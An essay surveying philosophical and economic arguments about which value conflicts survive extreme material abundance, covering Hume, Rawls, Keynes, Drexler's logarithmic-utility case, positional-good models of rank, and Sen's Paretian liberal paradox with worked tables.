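# Which human values stay in conflict under extreme material abundance

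## What abundance can settle and what it cannot

Extreme material abundance means that any good people or machines can produce or copy is available to everyone at almost no cost. No society has experienced it. Philosophers have used it since the eighteenth century as a thought experiment about property and justice, and economists have used it to ask what people would want once they had enough. Several heads of AI companies now forecast something like it. The forecast often comes with the claim that people fight because there is too little to go round, so enough wealth would end most conflicts.

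Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, hopes that conflicts over scarce resources will dissipate and make way for "a new era of peace and abundance", according to a profile in TIME. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, objected that land is finite and that somebody would still get rich by mining the asteroids. Hassabis answered with a weaker claim, that the world would stop being zero-sum (one side's gain would no longer be the other's loss) "at least from a resource perspective". He added that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with that.

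Others extend the claim from resources to values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of inference, records one speaker's argument that superintelligence would bring radical abundance and so relax or remove the trade-offs between value systems that scarcity causes. How much conflict this would resolve depends on how many of the trade-offs between value systems are due to scarcity.

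### Hume, Rawls and Keynes

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry* on morals, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined that nature gave everyone, without work or worry, whatever the greediest appetite could want. He thought every other virtue would flourish there, but nobody would have dreamed of justice, by which he chiefly meant the rules of property. There would be no reason to call a thing mine if, when someone took it, I needed only to reach out for another that was "equally valuable". His evidence was air and water, which people need more than anything else but leave undivided because they are plentiful. Where water is scarce and land is not, people own the water and leave the land in common.

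Abundance can settle conflicts over anything that has a substitute, but not over a dead mother's ring, because a replacement was never hers. Hume also made assumptions about character when he drew on the poets' golden age, which had rivers of wine and milk and was free of avarice, cruelty and ambition. Material plenty would not obviously remove ambition. Hume treated plenty and universal kindness as separate suppositions, either of which would make justice useless, but the golden age, his happiest scene, has both.

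In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999, revised from the 1971 edition) adopted Hume's account and called its conditions the circumstances of justice. These are the normal conditions under which cooperation is both possible and necessary. The main objective condition is moderate scarcity. The subjective conditions are that people have different plans of life and disagree about religion, philosophy and politics. Rawls's short formula requires both conflicting claims and moderate scarcity, so it seems to imply that abundance would make justice unnecessary, as Hume said.

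Two of Rawls's other remarks point the opposite way. The first is that no one can get everything they want, because "the mere existence of other persons prevents this"; it would be best for each person if everyone else joined in furthering that person's idea of the good. The second is that the ideals of saints and heroes "can be as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests". Two saints can disagree about how everyone should live even if neither lacks anything. The philosopher David Estlund similarly argued in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?* (2016) that justice might still apply among morally flawless people, which counts against Hume's supposition about kindness.

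The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), forecast that the standard of life in progressive countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that the struggle for subsistence might then be over. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Growth can meet the absolute needs, but the desire for superiority "may indeed be insatiable", because it rises with the general standard of life.

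Keynes based his conclusion on absolute needs and hardly returned to relative ones. He expected the love of money to lose its prestige, and honour to go to people who know how to enjoy the day. That would change what people compete at, but some would presumably still receive more honour than others.

### Drexler's thousandfold case

The engineer Eric Drexler gave the most exact modern version of the optimistic argument in *Paretotopian goal alignment* (2024), after presenting a first version in a 2018 talk in London. He treats utility, a number for how well an outcome meets a person's preferences, as the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much utility as going from $100 million to $200 million. There is evidence for roughly this relationship, though no survey has covered a world a thousand times richer. In *What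 Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson reports that life satisfaction rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries, with no clear point at which it stops.

Suppose two parties, A and B, each start with half a unit of resources. Drexler compares what happens when the total stays fixed, grows by half, or grows a thousandfold. The parties' utilities change as follows.

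| Total resources afterwards | Each party's gain from an equal split | A's gain from taking 90% | B's change if A takes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

With 50% growth, seizing 90% of the total more than doubles A's gain and leaves B poorer than at the start. With thousandfold growth, an equal split gives each party a gain of ln 1000, or 6.9, and seizing 90% adds only 0.59 to A's gain. B still ends up 200 times richer than before. Nearly any division is then a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one person better off by that person's own preferences and no one worse off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that decision-makers who understood the stakes might care much more about increasing the total than about getting a slightly larger share, but it adds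 that nothing guarantees abundance will be shared.

In every row of the table, the advantage of 90% over an equal split is ln 1.8, or 0.59. Under strictly logarithmic utility, then, growth doesn't reduce the gain from taking 90%; it only makes that gain small relative to the gain from growth. Drexler recognizes this problem and replies that people judge outcomes from their starting point. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be far keener to double that than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million, although both add the same utility under the formula. His argument therefore requires people to face the whole expansion as one decision. At 3.5% a year, the growth rate he gives as typical, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, and the gain from sharing a single year's growth is 0.03, compared with 0.59 for successfully taking 90%.

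His point about the risk of conflict strengthens the case. Suppose a failed grab leaves A with the half unit it began with. In the thousandfold case, A should then try only if the chance of failure is below about 8%. With 50% growth, the threshold is 59%. This difference follows from the logarithm without any psychological assumptions, provided that the whole expansion still depends on one decision.

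It does not do so for everyone. A satiable preference is one that a limited amount of resources almost fully meets, and people with such preferences are easier to reconcile than the table suggests. With a linear preference, each further unit counts as much as the last. A party with linear preferences values 90% of 1,000 units at 400 more than half of them, and should risk the grab at any chance of failure up to 44%. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that self-interested wants will fade quickly as people grow rich, but says that someone could coherently want ever more galaxies as collector's items. It also predicts that today's broad agreement on health and wealth will break down. People with different ends agree on those goods because they are useful for nearly any end, and once everyone has them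 in full, the differences between their ends will become apparent.

Drexler granted that concern for relative status can get in the way of agreement, but thought that great wealth would soften it somewhat. In the talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. He called power over others "problematic" and did not say that wealth would soften it. He also held that the causes of war have moved far from their roots in the competition for land, so the effects of that competition would continue after it ended.

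Abundance would settle at most part of the conflict in the South China Sea, which is one of his examples. He told his London audience that fighting over resources there would come to look absurd. Perhaps it would for fish and gas, but the governments concerned also claim sovereignty over particular reefs, and a thousandfold increase in fish would not resolve those claims.

### What growth multiplies

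Cheap goods do not by themselves amount to abundance. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, modelled an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply, one good in fixed supply, and a general resource that people use both to make the first good and to pay for everything. In equilibrium

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX),

where p is the price of the fixed good and S its supply, M is the total stock of the general resource, qX is what people spend on the machine-made good, and β and γ are the weights they place on the fixed good and the general resource. The price of the fixed good therefore rises only if spending on the cheap good falls, and that depends on appetite. People may answer a lower price by buying so much more that they spend as much as ever.

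When everyone has the same tastes and holdings, the dividing line falls at the logarithmic curve that Drexler used, where spending on the cheap good stays constant and so does the price of the fixed good, which nobody can make more of. If appetite for the cheap good fades faster than that, people have resources to spare and use part of them to bid for the fixed good. Extreme material abundance is the limiting case, in which people take all they want of producible goods at almost no cost. Each person's share of the fixed good is then a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the fixed asset itself, so those who already owned the asset keep an advantage.

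An economy of extreme abundance would have more manufactured goods, room, energy and computing power. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) counts energy among the scarcities that will remain decisive. That may be right for any near future, but the extreme case assumes that energy is plentiful. The paper also lists attention, care, legitimacy and ownership, whose scarcity is harder to assume away.

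Abundance cannot give everyone a high rank. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) discusses a world, imagined by Nick Bostrom, in which technology supplies virtually anything on request, and notes that even there not everyone can come first in a contest. Originals also stay scarce, because even an atom-for-atom copy has a different history. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as needs are met, value will move toward status and provenance, and proof that a human took part will become a luxury. People already pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because nobody can scale them up.

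Other people's conduct and the affection of a particular person are also not products. A machine might supply unlimited attentive company, but it could not supply an evening with a particular friend. The last case is public rules, because a community can have only one rule at a time on a given question. For example, a town either lets its shops open on Sunday or it does not. Extra room helps a little, because people who disagree can move apart and live under separate rules. This settles the conflict as long as neither group minds what the other does after the move.

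### Four kinds of value and a test

Four kinds of value are therefore candidates for lasting conflict. A *positional good* is one whose value to its holder depends on how much others have, so one person's gain in rank is another's loss. A *nosy preference*, which economists and philosophers also call "meddlesome" or "external", is a preference about how other people live their own lives. An *exclusive claim* is a claim to a particular thing, place, person or role that the claimant believes cannot be shared or replaced by a copy. A *sacred value* is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods.

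Simple utility functions show how the first three differ from an ordinary want. Let U be a person's utility and x the goods that person has. The test is whether both parties can have what they want once all resources are multiplied by 1,000.

| What the person cares about | Everyday example | Utility | After a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goods only | A warm house | U = ln x | Both houses are warm |
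| Own goods and rank | First prize at the village flower show | U = ln x + b·r, where r is 1 for the winner and 0 for anyone else | There is still one first prize |
| Own goods and another's conduct | Minding that the couple next door live together unmarried | U = ln x − c·a, where a is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not | The couple still either marry or do not |
| One unique item | Two sisters who both want their mother's ring | U = k·h, where h is 1 for the sister who has it and 0 for the other | There is still one ring |

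Growth changes only x in these formulas. The gardener who comes second gains 6.9 units from becoming a thousand times richer, but r stays at zero. Formal models of rank support the same point with far fewer simplifications. The third row involves a conflict only if the couple would rather stay as they are. Amartya Sen proved that, in such cases, respecting their liberty can clash with what everyone unanimously prefers. Power over others, which troubled both Hassabis and Drexler, belongs to two rows because it is a wish about what other people do and because only one of two rivals can have final control.

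A conflict that fails the test may still be settled. The sister who gives up the ring may take the house instead, and this kind of compensation ends many family quarrels.

Sacredness has no row in the table because it concerns what a person will accept in exchange for something, while the other three kinds describe what the person wants. It can apply to any of the three. If a sister's utility is the logarithm of her goods, plus k = 5 for having the ring, then about 148 times her present goods would make up for losing it. But if a developer asks a family to sell a parent's grave for a car park, there may be no amount of goods that would make up for the loss.

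A sacred value need not cause conflict. A vegetarian who would refuse any sum to eat a steak has no conflict with anyone until someone insists that she eat one. But when two people hold the same thing sacred and only one of them can have it, growth cannot resolve the conflict, because it cannot supply a second one and neither person will give up their claim for money.

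## Models of rank: why growth does not satisfy the wish to be ahead

Rank is the easiest of the four kinds of value to put into arithmetic. If n people stand in order from first to last, their ranks add up to

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

The ranks in a group of n people add up to n(n + 1)/2. If the ranks are written in a row and then again backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, and the two rows together contain every rank twice. For 100 people, the sum is 5,050 and the average rank is 50.5. The sum depends only on the number of people, so a thousandfold increase in income leaves it unchanged. Someone who climbs from 40th place to 10th pushes thirty other people down one place each.

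The formula fixes the number of places, but not the total satisfaction people get from them. If one gardener longs for first prize at the flower show and another entered to please his wife, total satisfaction is higher when the first gardener wins. But they are still in conflict as long as both would rather win. The models below describe what people do in that position and what they give up as a result.

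### From Veblen to Frank

The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people in rich societies buy many things to be seen with them, a habit he called conspicuous consumption. He thought that advancing industry might one day satisfy the wants for subsistence and comfort, but that it could never satisfy the wish for reputation, however fairly a community shared its wealth, because everyone wants to outdo everyone else.

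The British economist Fred Hirsch supplied the modern vocabulary in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He separated the material economy, whose output can keep rising, from the positional economy. The positional economy consists of things whose scarcity is absolute or socially imposed, such as old paintings and top jobs, and things that get worse as more people use them, such as a quiet stretch of countryside. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership. As those desires make up more of what people want, extra output does less to satisfy people.

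The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, contrasts him with the Club of Rome, which was then warning of starvation and overcrowding. Hirsch thought people could avert those disasters but that status would remain scarce. The review illustrates this with a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe for a better view, until everyone else does the same and nobody sees any better than before.

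Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepted that some goods have an inherently limited supply but found Hirsch's conclusion needlessly gloomy. One of Lee's examples of a good that growth cannot give everyone is a holiday home in the Hamptons, the fashionable shore near New York. Part of the home's value is simply that it is by the sea, and a richer society can build seaside houses elsewhere. The only part growth cannot provide is the value that comes from other people not having one.

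The economist Robert Frank used the idea to explain how one person's purchases can harm others. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) says a positional externality occurs when someone's new purchase changes how the positional goods that other people already own compare. If some job candidates start wearing tailored suits, the others make a worse impression in the suits they already own. The earlier *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) traced these losses to people caring more about relative position in some areas of life than in others. They therefore move money from things few people compare, such as savings, to things everybody compares, such as suits and houses.

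### A game for two neighbours

Suppose two neighbours each have $100,000 a year. Each can spend all of it privately, or put $40,000 into a car whose only use is to impress. Satisfaction is the logarithm of private spending, plus 0.6 for having the better car or minus 0.6 for having the worse one. If both buy the car or neither does, they rank equally and nothing is added or subtracted.

| Income of each | Neither buys | Only you buy | Only the neighbour buys | Both buy |
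|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 11.51 | 11.60 | 10.91 | 11.00 |
| $100 million | 18.42 | 18.51 | 17.82 | 17.91 |

Whatever the neighbour does, you do better by 0.09 if you buy the display. The neighbour faces the same choice, so you both buy and end up level, each $40,000 poorer. The second row repeats the game with incomes a thousand times higher and a display that costs $40 million. Every figure rises by 6.91, so the differences between them stay the same.

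The second row assumes that the price of impressing someone rises with income. If the old car still cost $40,000, two people with $100 million would both buy it without noticing, and one of them would then look for something more expensive. *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth* (Cooper and García-Peñalosa, 1998) lets people spend any amount on status. No fixed pair of amounts is stable, because either neighbour could get ahead by spending a dollar more, so in equilibrium each spends an unpredictable amount. With the same logarithm and the same 0.6, the paper's formula gives average spending on status, at any income, as 42% of income for two people and 79% in a group of five, where each person has four rivals to beat.

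Growth still makes the neighbours far better off in this game (17.91 against 11.00), but it doesn't recover the 0.51 that each of them loses by competing. Cooper and García-Peñalosa reached a much more pessimistic result by adding firms that can raise the prestige of status goods, through research or advertising, so that winning and losing both matter more. As prestige rises, consumers spend more on status goods and firms shift their research towards them, until nobody works on improving ordinary goods and average satisfaction falls from then on. That result depends on the strong assumption that firms can raise the prestige of status goods without limit.

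### Rank across a whole society

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models the more general case of a large population with unequal incomes. Each person divides income between ordinary goods and a visible good, and cares about both and about their rank in visible spending. The problem resembles a sealed-bid auction for rank, so the paper solves it with techniques from auction theory. In equilibrium, richer people spend more on the visible good, so everyone spends an inefficiently large amount on it and ends up at the rank their income would have given them anyway.

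When the society becomes richer, almost everyone spends more on display, and satisfaction is lower "at each income level". The comparison is between someone on $50,000 in a poor society and someone on $50,000 in a rich one, where the same income gives a lower rank. It does not cover people whose incomes rise along with everyone else's.

A stripped-down version of the model, simple enough to solve by hand, separates the two cases. Let the visible good have no use except display, and let satisfaction be private spending multiplied by the share of people one outranks. One more dollar of display costs a person with income z, who displays x, a fraction 1/(z − x) of their private spending. It raises the share they outrank by a fraction f(x)/F(x), where F is the share of people displaying less than x and f is the rate at which F rises. At the best choice these two fractions are equal, which gives

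x(z) = the average income of everyone poorer than z.

If incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, everyone displays half of what they have. There are two ways to give the person in the middle another $50,000.

| | Middle income | Spent on display | Left for private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes spread evenly from $0 to $100,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Everyone receives an extra $50,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
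| Everyone's income doubles | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

When everyone receives an equal grant, they spend all of it on display, because the people just below them have the same extra amount to spend. Doubling everyone's income also widens the gaps between incomes, so staying ahead takes no larger a share of income than before. The grant result is extreme because last place is worth nothing in this version of the model, so the poorest would spend everything to escape it. If last place has some value, people keep part of the grant, and the poorest keep all of it.

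Hopkins and Kornienko later found a similar pattern in *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* when they compared people at the same rank instead of the same income. Raising the lowest incomes helps the poorest people but intensifies competition, which can leave people in the middle worse off even if their incomes also rise. If everyone's income rises and the gaps do not shrink, everyone can gain. Abundance that closed the gaps would therefore intensify competition over whatever still distinguished people from one another.

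These models assume that people care about their rank. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) examines what changes if they care about distance, meaning how far others are above or below them. In the rank models, a person needs to outspend only those below, so larger fortunes at the top don't change how people in the middle behave. If people care about distance and enjoy being above others, larger fortunes at the top can lead those in the middle to spend more and leave them worse off on the same income.

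Hopkins's framework also allows for people who mind being below others but take no pleasure in being above them. Equal consumption would satisfy all of them at once, and abundance could bring it about for anything that can be produced. Abundance could not satisfy everyone who wants to be above the average, because distances from the average always add up to zero. The wish not to be behind is therefore much easier to satisfy than the wish to be ahead, though both are called envy.

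### Rank for its own sake and for what it brings

Frank's job candidate wants the job and may not care about suits at all. In another paper, *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argued that falling behind often brings large and tangible economic costs as well as bad feelings. In *A world without work?* (2025), the economist Vincenzo Alfano and the philosopher Pietro Maffettone give the example of parents who live where the quality of the school depends on the price of the house. They point out that these parents aren't being vain or irrational when they try to match what their neighbours spend.

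Extreme material abundance would remove much of this competition. If every child had an excellent free tutor, parents would not need to outbid each other for good teaching, though they might still compete for the one school whose name brings opportunities. If nobody depended on a job for income, a poor impression at an interview would matter much less. Some people who now compete for places to study law would presumably study botany instead.

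Other rewards of rank are harder to supply because they are not products. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) note in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* that rank also determines who gets attention, allies and mates. If two people want to marry the same person, for example, manufacturing more goods helps neither of them.

Alfano and Maffettone rely on a 2015 review by the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues, who concluded that status is a fundamental human motive. By that they meant, among other things, that people everywhere pursue status as an end in itself and that having or lacking it affects their long-term health. It is hard to test in ordinary life whether people would want rank if it brought them nothing else, because high rank nearly always brings better treatment too. Laboratory experiments with anonymous subjects can test this better.

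### When every good is free

In Ralph Williams's story "Business as Usual, During Alterations" (1958), two machines appear one morning outside a city hall. Each has two pans and makes an exact copy in one of whatever someone puts in the other, including another machine. Within hours, anyone can have a copy of anything that somebody else has. According to the "Matter Duplication" entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, other writers of the period expected such a device to bring ruin, and one of them, George O. Smith, invented a metal that no machine could copy so that his characters would still have money. Williams's characters adapt instead, including a grocer who can no longer sell beans and plans a shop with one of every fancy food in the world.

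The grocer would be selling novelty, which the duplicator cannot make. It cannot make achievement either. Copying a medical diploma a million times would not produce any doctors, and the diploma would no longer impress anyone. Any object would start to lose its prestige as soon as people began to copy it.

In the two neighbours' game, this would end the waste, because both would have the impressive car without giving up anything for it. A person who ate only for health and pleasure could ignore the grocer, much as some people today retire early on modest savings and stop competing. But a neighbour who still wanted to be ahead would have to find something else to compete over.

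Alfano and Maffettone argue that human time would still confer status if goods were free. In their thought experiment, a machine makes any good, and most services, at no cost. At first only some people own it, and then everyone does. An €870 pair of Prada trainers carries status now because most people won't or can't pay for it, and would carry none if anyone could have a perfect copy. Each person would still have only 24 hours in a day, so people who cared about status would prefer versions of things that someone had spent hours on. Free goods would be useless as payment, so they would have to trade their own hours for those hours. Alfano and Maffettone expect work, wages and money to survive for this reason, along with inequality, because some people's time would be in greater demand than others'.

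Alfano and Maffettone admit that their argument, which depends on something staying scarce, fails if the machine can also copy people. A more practical problem is that a perfect machine could copy the small flaws that mark a handmade shirt, so buyers would need proof that a shirt was handmade. They mention a shirtmaker that sells embroidered initials to make machine-made shirts look handmade.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a market for human involvement, in which cryptographic records would prove that a person was involved. Pouring coffee by hand would become a performance. Customers would pay the greatest premium for another person's undivided attention.

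The economist Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, bases a similar forecast on the history of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Americans eat more than they did then, but there is a limit to how much anyone can eat, so spending moved elsewhere. Imas expects the same to happen with manufactured goods, with spending moving to a "relational sector" of teachers, nurses, performers and craftspeople, where the human being is part of what the customer wants. This sector would keep growing because desires that rest on comparison are hard to satisfy. Imas supports this with experiments in which people valued a thing more when others could not have it.

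Philip Trammell, another economist, replied that the rich have bought more human performance than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people who are now hundreds of times richer spend almost nothing on performers, because inventors kept offering them new things made by machines. This is a serious objection to Imas's forecast about spending and jobs, but it weakens the claim about rank less. A new invention also sets its first owners apart until their neighbours get one, though under extreme material abundance that would take only hours.

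Competition for rank may not shift to human time, either. Cross and colleagues point out that accents, slang and badges work as signals although they take almost nothing to produce. They stay reliable because people caught faking them are penalized. A society could therefore rank its members by manners or by knowledge of dead languages without anyone hiring anyone else. That would weaken the case for future employment, but still only one person could hold the top place.

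### Many ladders

The most hopeful reply is that people need not all compete in a single ranking. A chess champion, a pastry cook and a breeder of prize rabbits can each be first in their own field. Willemyns makes this reply to Imas in *At least you're likable*, using the contrast of "Nosedive", a television drama in which everyone competes in one ranking. Willemyns argues that this need not happen when human presence is the scarce good, because every field has its own leading figures.

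New status hierarchies seem easy to start. Cross and colleagues simulated small societies of language-model agents that shopped and went on first dates. Even at fixed prices, the agents bought more status goods when they had a social life. Influential agents that rewarded or rebuked others' choices could also split a group into subcultures with their own symbols. This is weak evidence about people, because language models learn from what people have written about fashion, but it suggests that social approval alone, without any change in price, can create a new status hierarchy.

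Extra rankings help only if people disagree about how much each one matters. In a simple model, each person gives every ranking a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and judges their standing by their weighted average rank. If all n people use the same weights, their averages still add up to n(n + 1)/2, however many rankings there are. For example, one of two people may be better at chess and the other at gardening. If both give the two pursuits equal weight, each has an average rank of 1.5. If each gives 0.8 to their own strength and 0.2 to the other's, each has an average of 1.2, and no single ranking could place both of them that near the top.

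Having separate status ladders, such as chess and medicine, works well for people who care mainly about the opinion of their own circle, which can be small. It stops working when people also rank the ladders. If a chess player's family thinks only medicine counts, and he cares what they think, chess adds little to his status however well he plays. Money has long been a common scale for comparing people in different fields, such as a surgeon and a cook. Extreme abundance would weaken that scale, and fame could replace it.

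A second limit is the size of the audience each person needs. For everyone to be first in a ranking of 1,000 people, there must be as many rankings as people, so the average person must appear in 1,000 of them, winning one and losing 999. Sixteen waking hours would leave less than a minute a day for each. With groups of ten, the average person would belong to ten groups and have about an hour and a half a day for each, which is at least possible. So perhaps everyone can be the best at something in a circle of friends, such as baking, but not everyone can be famous. Artificial admirers would not change this for long, because having a million of them would not set a person apart once anyone could order that many.

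How much people waste in competing for status partly depends on what they compete over. Henderson's *Some status games are worth playing* recounts the economist Roger Congleton's argument that not all contests for status are wasteful. Two donors who compete to give a town the better library leave it with more of lasting use than two who compete to put on the better fireworks display. A society might steer people toward the more useful contests, but if two donors each want to be the town's greatest benefactor, one of them will still be disappointed.

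Separate status hierarchies also do little for someone who wants a particular position. A woman who wants to lead her country will not settle for leading a rabbit breeders' association, because national office carries power over decisions that affect everyone. Creating more medals and honorary titles would not help her either, since a country can have only one head of government at a time.

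## The conflict between personal liberty and unanimous preference

Most people, including those with no political ambition, want to change how some other people live. They would like their neighbours to stop eating meat, for example, or to go back to church. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved that such nosy preferences can bring personal liberty into conflict with something everybody wants. His proof does not assume scarcity, so the conflict can arise even under extreme material abundance.

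In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) began with choices that seem to be one person's business. In his examples, you should be free to choose the colour of your walls even if most people would like them white, and to sleep on your belly even if the majority is "nosey enough to feel that you must sleep on your back". He asked whether a society could guarantee a very small amount of this freedom and also follow its members' preferences whenever they all agree.

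### Three conditions and a proof

The theorem concerns rules that combine everyone's rankings of the possible states of society into a single ranking for society. A state is a complete description of society, so two states may differ only in the colour of your walls.

Sen put three conditions on the rule. It must work for any rankings people might have (unrestricted preferences). If everyone prefers x to y, it must rank x above y (the Pareto principle). And it must make at least two people each decisive over at least one pair of states (minimal liberalism). Being decisive over a pair means that society ranks the state you prefer above the other, whatever anyone else prefers. For example, you might be decisive over a world where your walls are pink and an otherwise identical world where they are white.

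The resulting ranking must also be free of cycles. If society ranked x above y, y above z and z above x, there would be no best option to choose, because each would be ranked below another.

No rule can do all of this. Geist (2009) sets out the proof in three cases in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, lecture slides named after Sen's article. Suppose Ada is decisive over one pair of states and Ben over another. The rule must work for any set of rankings, so one set for which it fails is enough to rule it out. The table lists each person's ranking from best to worst.

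| Pairs | Ada's ranking | Ben's ranking | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have x and y | x, y | y, x | x above y (Ada's right), y above x (Ben's right) |
| Ada has x and y, Ben has z and x | x, y, z | y, z, x | x above y (Ada's right), y above z (both agree), z above x (Ben's right) |
| Ada has x and y, Ben has z and w | w, x, y, z | y, z, w, x | x above y (Ada's right), y above z (both agree), z above w (Ben's right), w above x (both agree) |

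Each row starts and ends with the same option, so society's ranking contains a cycle. The proof also works in a larger society if everyone else shares the preferences on which Ada and Ben agree.

Geist explains why it doesn't help for society to pick an option without ranking them all. If an option is ruled out whenever everybody prefers another available option, or whenever a decisive person prefers the other option in their pair, then every option is ruled out under the rankings in the table.

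### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

Sen's own example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Prude would prefer that nobody read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks that would do less harm. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy it even more if Prude had to read it, and he least wants it to go unread.

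Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does seems to be Prude's business, and he would rather not read it, so society should rank "nobody" above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does seems to be Lewd's business, and he wants to read it, so society should rank "Lewd" above "nobody". Respecting liberty therefore means giving the book to Lewd. But both men would rather Prude had it, so under the Pareto principle society should rank "Prude" above "Lewd", which makes the ranking circular.

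*Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2019) traces the cycle to information that the rule ignores. The rule never uses Lewd's opinion on whether Prude or nobody should read, or Prude's opinion on whether Lewd or nobody should read. Without those opinions, the rule's inputs are the same as if both people preferred Prude reading to Lewd reading, Lewd reading to nobody reading, and nobody reading to Prude reading, even though their actual rankings are consistent.

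### A copy for everyone

The story seems to depend on a shortage of books. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two men's choices are not independent, because at most one of them can read the copy. It suggests giving each person a separate world that only their own actions can alter, and treating society as the combination of these worlds.

If books are free, Prude and Lewd can each read a book or not, so there are four possible states. Suppose Prude loses 1 unit of utility if he reads the book himself and 2 if Lewd reads it, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads it himself and 2 if Prude reads it.

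| | Lewd does not read | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude does not read** | Prude 0, Lewd 0 | Prude −2, Lewd +1 |
| **Prude reads** | Prude −1, Lewd +2 | Prude −3, Lewd +3 |

Prude is better off by 1 if he leaves the book alone, and Lewd is better off by 1 if he reads it, whatever the other does. Free choice therefore leads to the top right corner, where only Lewd reads. Both men would prefer the bottom left corner, where only Prude reads, because Prude would have −1 instead of −2 and Lewd would have 2 instead of 1. The economist Ben Fine noticed in 1975 that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for himself and both end up with less than they could have had.

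More wealth would not resolve the conflict, because it would raise all eight numbers equally, as in the game between the two neighbours. The conflict would end if neither man cared what the other read. Lewd would then read the book, Prude would not, and each would have what he wanted.

Both men prefer the bottom left corner to the result of free choice only because each cares more about the other's reading than about his own. A weaker interest in each other's reading would not bring liberty into conflict with unanimous preference. If Lewd did not care what Prude read, free choice would still leave Prude unhappy, but no other state would suit both men better. Liberty would then favour one man over the other, as it often does, without going against a preference they share. Sen's theorem therefore describes a special case of a wider conflict between one person's liberty and another's preferences,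 and abundance resolves neither the special case nor the wider conflict.

The special case requires less extreme preferences when more people are involved. Suppose three neighbours would each gain 1 from painting their own house purple and lose 0.6 for each other purple house. Paint is free. Each neighbour paints, whatever the others do, and ends up with 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. All three would be better off with no purple houses, although none of them dislikes any one neighbour's purple house as much as they like their own. With 101 neighbours, a loss of just over 0.01 per house would be enough. This assumes that the hundredth purple house bothers people as much as the first, which it probably wouldn't.

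### Rights that people can waive

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should be able to give up a right when using it would backfire. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* calls this a system of alienable rights. Roughly, a person's right to have x instead of y lapses if other people's rights and unanimous preferences would then lead from x to something the person likes no better than y.

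When there is only one copy of the book, Prude has the right to put "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". If Prude uses this right, Lewd can use his own right to put "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and Prude gets the outcome he likes least. So Prude waives his right and reads the book.

Waiving a right looks more natural in Gibbard's own example, which Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) retells. Alice would most like to marry Bob, then Charlie, then nobody. Bob would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Alice than see her marry Charlie. Charlie doesn't mind either way. If everyone insists on their rights, Bob turns Alice down and she marries Charlie, though Alice and Bob would both have preferred to marry each other. If Bob foresees this, he may well waive his right to stay single and propose to Alice.

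However, the waiver in Gibbard's system is automatic and depends on what other people say they want, which gives them a reason to lie. Suppose Lewd would never read the book himself but would love to see Prude read it. If he is honest, nobody reads it. If he pretends that he will read it unless Prude does, Prude's right lapses and Lewd gets his favourite outcome. The right does not protect Prude very well if Lewd can remove it with a false threat.

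Abundance also makes it harder to resolve the conflict by waiving rights. When there was only one copy of the book, Lewd could not read it while Prude had it, so Prude's waiver was enough. When copies are unlimited, Lewd can pick up another, so he has to waive his right to read as well.

### Limits on meddling

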